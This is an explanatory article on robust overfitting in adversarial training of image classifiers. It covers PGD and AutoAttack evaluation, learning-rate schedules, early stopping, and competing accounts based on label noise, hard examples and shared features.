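# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and whether smoother activation functions reduce it

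## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for it to overfit?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. A program slightly alters each training photograph to make the network's answer as wrong as possible, and the network learns from the altered version instead of the original. The method has held up where many other defences failed, but a network often becomes most robust partway through training and then loses some of that robustness, even as its results on the training images keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their main experiment, it reduced accuracy on altered test images by about eight percentage points. One proposed remedy is to replace the network's activation function, a small component, with a smoother one.

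### Adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation, chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong. Ideally, "small" would mean that no person could notice the change. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) points out that this idea is hard to turn into a working definition, so researchers usually cap the size of the perturbation instead.

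The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε. The most common measure of a perturbation δ is its ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels. The main alternative, the ℓ2 norm, measures the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. Most experiments on robust overfitting use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

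A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose an input has two values, (0.3, 0.1), and the classifier has weights (2, −1). The score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a positive score means the correct class. To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker reduces the first value by ε, which takes 2ε off the score, and raises the second by ε, which takes off another ε. The total drop is 3ε, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.2, 0.2) and the score falls to 0.2, so the prediction is still correct. Raising ε to 0.2 changes the input to (0.1, 0.3) and the score to −0.1, which makes the prediction wrong. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

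Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the best attack on a linear score changes each input value according to the sign of its weight. These changes add up, so the damage grows with the number of values even when the limit on each change stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who can change each by 8/255 can move a linear score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its contributions mostly cancel, which is also why training on noisy images is a poor defence. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and one trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%.

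### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers:

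min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that attack.

For the two-value classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.47 on the original input, 0.60 under the worst perturbation at ε = 0.1, and 0.74 at ε = 0.2. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 can reduce the 0.74 loss by raising the score on the original input or by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights.

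Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its signs show, for each value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
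4. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending its negative. After the attack, the training program updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, then runs new attacks on the next images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

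Training with an N-step attack takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). The fast gradient sign method reduces this by taking one large step instead. Against a linear classifier, one step finds the worst point because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss the worst point. The network's input curvature is how fast the gradient changes with the input.

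Danskin's theorem guarantees that the weight update reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for their networks, partly because their activation function has a kink. They relied instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

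### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack within a given budget. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Each robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because an adversarial example may exist even if the attack fails to find it.

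PGD can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to its fixed step size, which is rarely the right one, and to the loss it usually maximizes. When a network assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

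Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so AutoAttack tends to give lower accuracy than PGD alone. On one published defence, accuracy was 79.67% under the PGD version with the usual loss and 40.22% under the full set. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published networks, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard test in recent work, including *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*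 (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026).

Many experiments replace plain adversarial training with a variant called TRADES. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, divide a network's errors under attack into inputs it gets wrong even without a perturbation and inputs it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push them across. (The point (0.3, 0.1) above is of the second kind when ε = 0.2.) The TRADES objective has a term for each: L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), where f(x) is the network's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whatever the correct label. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions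 are. The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The measured difference between TRADES and plain PGD training depends on the evaluation. Croce and Hein list reported robust accuracies of 56.43% for a TRADES network and 58% for a PGD-trained one from Rice and colleagues, but under AutoAttack the two are almost equal, at 53.08% and 53.42%.

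### Activation functions

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum x through an activation function σ. Without activation functions, a network with any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear classifier like the one above. ReLU, the most familiar activation function, outputs zero when x is negative and leaves x unchanged when it is positive. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies x by sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

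| Input x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| SiLU | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| Slope of SiLU | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.09 |

ReLU and SiLU have similar overall shapes, apart from SiLU's shallow dip below zero. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, whereas SiLU's changes gradually. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) calls an activation smooth if its slope is continuous everywhere, so SiLU is smooth and ReLU is not. A smooth function can still bend sharply. The usual measure of its sharpest bend is the activation curvature, max |σ''|, which is 0.5 for SiLU.

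### What counts as overfitting

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't apply to new images. In ordinary deep learning this does surprisingly little harm. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still keep improving on test data, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues showed that doing so is a mistake in adversarial training, where robust accuracy on test images can fall late in training while robust accuracy on training images still rises.

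Robust overfitting appears under the same attack that the network trained against, and it can be detected only on images held back from training. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, which is Wong and colleagues' name for a failure of training with a one-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD suddenly collapses towards zero, even on the training images, while accuracy against the one-step attack can rise sharply, as Teymourian and colleagues note.

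Papers sometimes confuse two measures used to describe robust overfitting. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, at the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The best-to-final drop is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the end of training. Only the drop measures robust overfitting directly, because a network can have a wide gap from early in training without ever getting worse on the test set.

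Neither number measures how robust the network is. The table below gives invented figures, in per cent and percentage points, for a baseline and three modified networks.

| Network | Training, end | Test, best | Test, end | Gap at end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85 | 52 | 45 | 40 | 7 |
| A | 60 | 52 | 45 | 15 | 7 |
| B | 85 | 46 | 45 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 57 | 48 | 42 | 9 |

Network A cuts the gap by 25 points, but only because it does worse on the training images. On test images it matches the baseline exactly. Network B has almost no drop because it never reaches a good peak. Network C has the widest gap and the largest drop, but it is the best choice because it is more robust than the baseline at both checkpoints.

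Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that was most robust on held-out images, avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy. For someone who already stops early, a remedy for robust overfitting is useful only if it raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy or brings some other benefit, such as higher clean accuracy.

Network A is realistic. When Singla and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap at the end of training shrank from 33.2 points to 7.2. Final robust test accuracy was 49.25% with ReLU and 48.91% with SiLU.

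## How large is robust overfitting, and when in training does it appear?

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks to study how robustness changes late in adversarial training. They report robust error, which is the percentage of images that a network misclassifies under attack, or 100% minus robust accuracy.

### The learning curve

Their main experiment trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. As is routine in deep learning, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, during training. It went from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, then to 0.001 at epoch 150.

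Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. Just after the first learning rate cut, robust test error fell suddenly to its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy did not reveal the overfitting.

### Other datasets and other attacks

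Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives errors in per cent.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Rise | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
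| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

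Robust error rose in all eight settings. On the three smaller datasets, it rose less under the ℓ2 budget, perhaps because that budget is milder. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 443/255, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

The ImageNet figures are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues did not train these networks from scratch. They took robust networks that another group had released and kept training them at low learning rates. At its best checkpoint, the ℓ∞ network improved on its starting point, from 66.4% robust error to 62.7%, and then it deteriorated. Its error fluctuated so much that the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.9 points, and setting one lucky low point against the average of several noisy epochs exaggerates the drop. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so this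 network was getting worse at recognising images in general. (The paper is also inconsistent about the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet, which it gives as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.)

Training with a one-step attack also produced robust overfitting. When the step size was small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training.

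### The role of the learning rate

Because robustness peaked soon after the first learning rate cut, Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would prevent the decline. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18, a smaller network that they also used for most of their later experiments. One schedule lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, another lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, and a third lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. A fourth, "cyclic" schedule raised the rate from zero to 0.2 and then lowered it again.

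Robust overfitting occurred under all of these learning-rate schedules, though with smoother curves, and none matched the best checkpoint of the schedule with sudden cuts. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a drop, since its best checkpoint fell near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also reports that test loss under attack eventually began to rise under another schedule that rises and falls once, when training used the usual loss function.

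Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a model without cutting the learning rate, and its robust test accuracy held steady to the end. When they did cut the rate, robust overfitting followed immediately, whichever epoch they chose. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, from no cut to division by 20, and larger cuts always led to more overfitting.

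The SVHN runs suggest that a low learning rate matters more than the cut itself. Robust overfitting began before the first cut in these runs, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. But their learning rate started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 networks reached only at epoch 100. The ℓ∞ ImageNet network also deteriorated at a constant learning rate of 0.001.

Keeping the learning rate high is a poor remedy by itself, because cutting it also produces the peak in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.1 only to 0.05, the best robust error was 49.3%, compared with 46.7% for the usual cut to 0.01 and 46.0% for a cut to 0.006. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) instead moved quickly through the low-rate phase, halving the rate every epoch after the 75th. This prevented overfitting on CIFAR-10, but the paper describes the schedule as a form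 of early stopping.

Wang and colleagues argue that smaller weight updates cause this by letting the network memorise finer details of the training images. To test this, they collected adversarial examples that a network had misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later checkpoints. The network classified most of them correctly after a learning-rate cut, but without one it still got fewer than 25% right after epoch 150.

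Memorisation alone would explain a widening gap between training and test accuracy, but not a fall in test accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain the fall using non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a photograph of a cat. If the network memorises the altered photograph as a cat, it learns to treat those patterns as evidence for "cat". Test images of dogs contain the same patterns, so an attack can more easily push them into the wrong class.

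This account predicts that if the network often mistook cats for dogs in training before the learning rate cut, it should more often mistake dogs for cats on the test set afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation between pairs of classes grew steadily after a cut and stayed close to zero without one. The result fits their explanation, though it is only a correlation. They have more direct evidence that the learning rate controls when overfitting starts, because they changed the rate and observed the effect.

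### Bigger networks and double descent

Classical statistics treats overfitting as a result of excess complexity. As a model grows, its test error should fall at first and then rise once the model has enough freedom to fit noise. In deep networks, test error often falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent. Researchers commonly cite the second fall to explain why very large networks generalise well.

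Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10, and at every width the final network was considerably less robust than the best checkpoint. Robust test error still followed a double descent curve as width increased. These two results seem to conflict, because longer training also makes a model more complex in effect by letting it fit its data more closely. Training long enough might therefore be expected to bring a second fall in robust test error.

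With the usual width factor of 10, robust error was 43.2% at best and 51.4% at the end of training, as quoted above. Doubling the width factor to 20, the largest that Rice and colleagues' hardware could handle, lowered these figures to 41.8% and 48.8%, but error still rose by seven points late in training. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, since extra width improves robustness even though extra epochs reduce it.

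### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Researchers regarded this as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3%.

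Part of the explanation is how long each network trained. The public TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76, which amounts to early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for 200 epochs, its robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6% under their slightly stronger attack. The early-stopped PGD network had an error of 43.2% under the same attack. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein later found TRADES and PGD nearly tied, which supports the conclusion that TRADES was not clearly more robust.

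In those comparisons, Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by looking at the test set. As they pointed out, this makes a network look a little better than it is, because it picks the lowest of 200 test errors. They therefore set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint that did best on those 1,000. Its robust test error was 46.9%, only 0.2 points higher than the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

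### Standard remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues then tried methods that reduce overfitting in ordinary training, using the ResNet-18 and tuning the strength of each method:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation add a penalty for large weights to the loss. The ℓ1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights and the ℓ2 penalty is the sum of their squares.
- Cutout hides a random patch of each training image.
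- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- Pseudo-labelling adds 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier has labelled.

| Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 8.8 or 5.0 |
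| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Pseudo-labelled extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

The ℓ2 row of the paper's main table misprints the rise as 55.2, which is the final error, and the published conference version has the same mistake. Subtracting 46.4 from 55.2 gives 8.8, which matches the rise in the appendix. But the appendix also lists the final error as 51.4%, which would make the rise 5.0. Both final errors are well above the 46.9% from early stopping, so the main conclusion is the same either way.

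None of the methods ended training with a lower error than early stopping. Strong weight penalties completely removed both the robust generalisation gap and the late decline, but only by constraining the network so much that its final robustness was worse. Cutout reduced the decline without ending it. With mixup, robust test error was noisy but generally kept falling, so mixup countered robust overfitting to some extent, though its best checkpoint was hardly better than that of plain training.

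With extra data, the 6.9-point rise in the table is mostly noise, according to Rice and colleagues, because robust test error fluctuated by almost ten points across epochs without a clear upward trend. Choosing a good checkpoint still mattered. Extra data with early stopping reached a robust test error of 40.2%, and was the only approach in the study that clearly improved on early stopping alone. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* also found much milder overfitting with 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

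### What early stopping gives up

Clean accuracy often keeps improving after robustness has peaked, so stopping training early loses that improvement. Wang and colleagues measured both effects for plain PGD training with a budget of 8/255, using held-out images to choose the best checkpoint. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end |
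|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.61 | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.38 | 87.04 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.94 | 56.39 | 24.84 | 19.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.29 | 48.70 | 17.29 | 14.19 |

Stopping early leaves the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5.2 points more robust accuracy and 3.1 points less clean accuracy than training to the end. For the Wide ResNet, robust accuracy is 6.1 points higher and clean accuracy only 0.7 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the loss in clean accuracy (3.4 points) is slightly larger than the gain in robust accuracy (3.1 points).

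In the same experiments, the size of the drop depended on the attack. The robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.51% to 46.20% under 20-step PGD, a drop of 6.3 points, compared with 5.2 under AutoAttack. In all four rows, the drop was smaller under AutoAttack, by about a fifth to a third.

### Recent measurements and other architectures

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150 as in the original study. Robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end of training. The decline was much smaller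 with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they scan the image with small filters. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others. The evidence for robust overfitting in vision transformers is less direct. Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of a small vision transformer and found that the last one relied less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They had seen the same change accompany robust overfitting in convolutional networks. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found no need to train for more epochs to gain robustness, which is compatible with robustness either declining or levelling off with further training.

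Theory suggests that transformers need not show robust overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can fit its adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. The proof requires a class signal strong enough relative to the noise and a perturbation budget small enough relative to the signal. It also assumes artificial data in which one patch carries the whole signal and the others are pure noise, so it doesn't establish what happens on photographs.

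In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) report best and final accuracy for state space models, which read an image as a long sequence of pixels and update an internal state as they go. After 180 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10, four such models without attention had lost less than one point of robust accuracy from their best checkpoints. A fifth model, Mega, includes attention, and its accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 40.53% to 30.68%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to the added complexity of attention.

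In their AutoAttack tests, however, Mega's accuracy fell only from 25.79% to 25.26%. At the supposedly best checkpoint, PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 15% of the test images, and by the end of training it missed far fewer. Most of Mega's ten-point drop under PGD therefore came from PGD becoming better at finding adversarial examples that had existed all along.

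## Which training examples does the network overfit to?

Wang and colleagues showed that after a learning rate cut, a network memorises perturbed training images that it could not fit before. Other groups have asked which images these are and why fitting them does harm. Different groups attribute the harm to the images that are hardest to classify under attack, the labels on those images, images that the network already fits well, or a change in the features the network relies on. Any explanation must also account for the effect of the perturbation budget.

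### The effect of the perturbation budget

Adversarial training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, which hardly overfits. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at its own training budget. Robust overfitting was absent at small budgets and pronounced at large ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under ℓ2 budgets. Wei and colleagues saw the same trend between 2/255 and 8/255.

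The trend reverses at still larger budgets. Wang and colleagues tested budgets up to 20/255 and found the most overfitting at about 10/255. The table shows robust accuracy from Wei and colleagues in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

| Training budget | Best checkpoint | End | Drop | Drop as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
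| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

The drop is smaller in percentage points for these networks, but their best robust accuracy is also lower. As a share of that best accuracy, the drop barely changes.

All the explanations below predict more overfitting as the budget grows towards 8/255. Their proponents often cite this trend as support, but it can't show which is right.

### Memorising the hardest images

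In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) first tested whether networks can memorise adversarial examples. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so a network could fit them only by memorising each image. When they trained a Wide ResNet on these images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, plain PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the adversarial examples.

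Networks could fit random labels with TRADES but not with ordinary PGD training, because the TRADES loss includes a term for clean images. That term let the network memorise the clean images first and their perturbed versions later. PGD training has no such term, and its gradients changed abruptly when the weights changed slightly. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started PGD training with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed ones, the network could fit random labels too.

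This experiment shows what a network can memorise, but not what it memorises when the labels are correct. Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that in that case one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, cause the overfitting. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer to it or across it. A classifier's predictions for these images should be less confident, but one-hot labels train it towards complete confidence. On this account, the network eventually fits these labels by memorising the hard images, which makes it less robust on test images.

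Besides the effect of the budget, the evidence is that networks agree on which images are hard. Two networks were trained from different random starting weights, and the training images were ranked by each network's loss on them under attack. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, so the networks agreed on which of two images was harder more than 90% of the time. Difficulty is therefore largely a property of the image, but this agreement doesn't show that hard images cause overfitting.

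In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by their average loss under attack over all of training, to see when the network fits the hard ones. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. The loss fell fastest for the easiest group early in training, but late in training it fell fastest for the hard groups, just as robust test error was rising. This timing fits the explanation that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, but the lower learning rate could have caused both changes.

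### Labels that no longer fit the image

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that an attack can make a correct label partly wrong. Suppose 100 nearly identical photographs show cats, and an attack makes each one slightly ambiguous, so that "cat" is the right answer with a probability of only 0.9. Accurate labels would be "cat" for about 90 of them and something else for the other 10. Adversarial training keeps the label "cat" on all 100, so about 10 labels are wrong, and the slight distortion of every image can have the same effect as mislabelling a tenth of the dataset.

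They prove a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, p. Without a term that vanishes for large datasets, it is

p ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M

Here q is the data quality, meaning the average probability that a clean image belongs to its labelled class. L limits how fast that probability can change with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature within the budget. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with the budget and shrinks as quality improves. If every clean image certainly belonged to its labelled class, q would be 1 and the formula would not guarantee any noise. The formula assumes that the attack uses the true class probabilities. A real attack uses the network's estimates, and a second version of the theorem allows for their errors.

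Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on this fixed set without further attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted badly. Networks trained on the original images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, did not. Overfitting therefore doesn't require attacks that adapt to the network as it trains.

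However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because an adversarial perturbation also adds non-robust features of the wrong class and random noise does not. Wang and colleagues added such features to clean images at several strengths before adversarial training. Stronger features led to a larger fall in robust test accuracy after a learning rate cut, but the fall was much smaller without the cut. The two groups may be describing the same problem, because the label "cat" is wrong for the dog features added to a cat image.

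A cleaner test is to change the labels but keep the same images. When Dong, Liu and Shang blended the one-hot labels with the predictions of an earlier robust network, the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.9 points to 0.3, and accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose. This is good evidence that one-hot labels contribute to overfitting, though it doesn't show that those labels are wrong in the sense of the theorem.

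The label-noise account also led Dong, Liu and Shang to expect double descent during very long training, since ordinary training can show it when many labels are wrong. They ran adversarial training at a fixed learning rate for much longer than usual. In a fairly large network, robust test error rose and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it rose without falling again, and a small network improved throughout. The runs by Rice and colleagues were too short to show a second fall this late.

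### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues also blame one-hot labels, but for a different reason. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "car" and "truck", so relying on them raises the score of a wrong class, which a one-hot label penalises. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels. But wheels also help to distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, so relying less on them makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

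Wei and colleagues measured this by calculating how much each internal feature contributed to a class's score on perturbed test images, then averaging the results into a profile for each class. They calculated how similar the profiles were for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. With ten classes, the maximum total is 90. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the total was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. At 2/255, the total hardly differed between the best and last checkpoints. At 16/255, it was only 17.5 even at the best checkpoint. Wei and colleagues suggest that overfitting is milder at very large budgets because the network has fewer shared features to lose.

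The evidence from real networks is all correlational. The total also fell, to 2.1, when a network trained with a one-step attack suffered catastrophic overfitting, so losing shared features may be a symptom of lost robustness rather than its cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports a somewhat different result. Its network still correctly classified the clean versions of test images on which it had lost robustness late in training, which suggests that it had kept the main features of each class but had less margin for error.

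Wei and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear classifier, adversarial training above a certain perturbation budget gives shared features no weight, even though using them would make the classifier more robust. But the proof concerns the end point of training, so it doesn't explain why a network would first learn these features and then drop them. A direct test would be to force a real network to keep its shared features and check whether it stays robust.

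### Do hard or easy images do the damage?

Removing images from the training set gives more direct evidence. Three groups did this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, but they ranked the images differently:

- Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, used learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly.
- Liu and colleagues used the average loss over the whole of training.
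- Yu and colleagues used the current loss, at whatever point training had reached.

| Ranking | Images used for training | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stability | All but the least stable 30% or so | None |
| Learning stability | All but an equal number chosen at random | Yes |
| Average loss | Only the 10,000 easiest | None |
| Average loss | Only 10,000 chosen at random | Yes |
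| Average loss | Only the 10,000 hardest | More severe |
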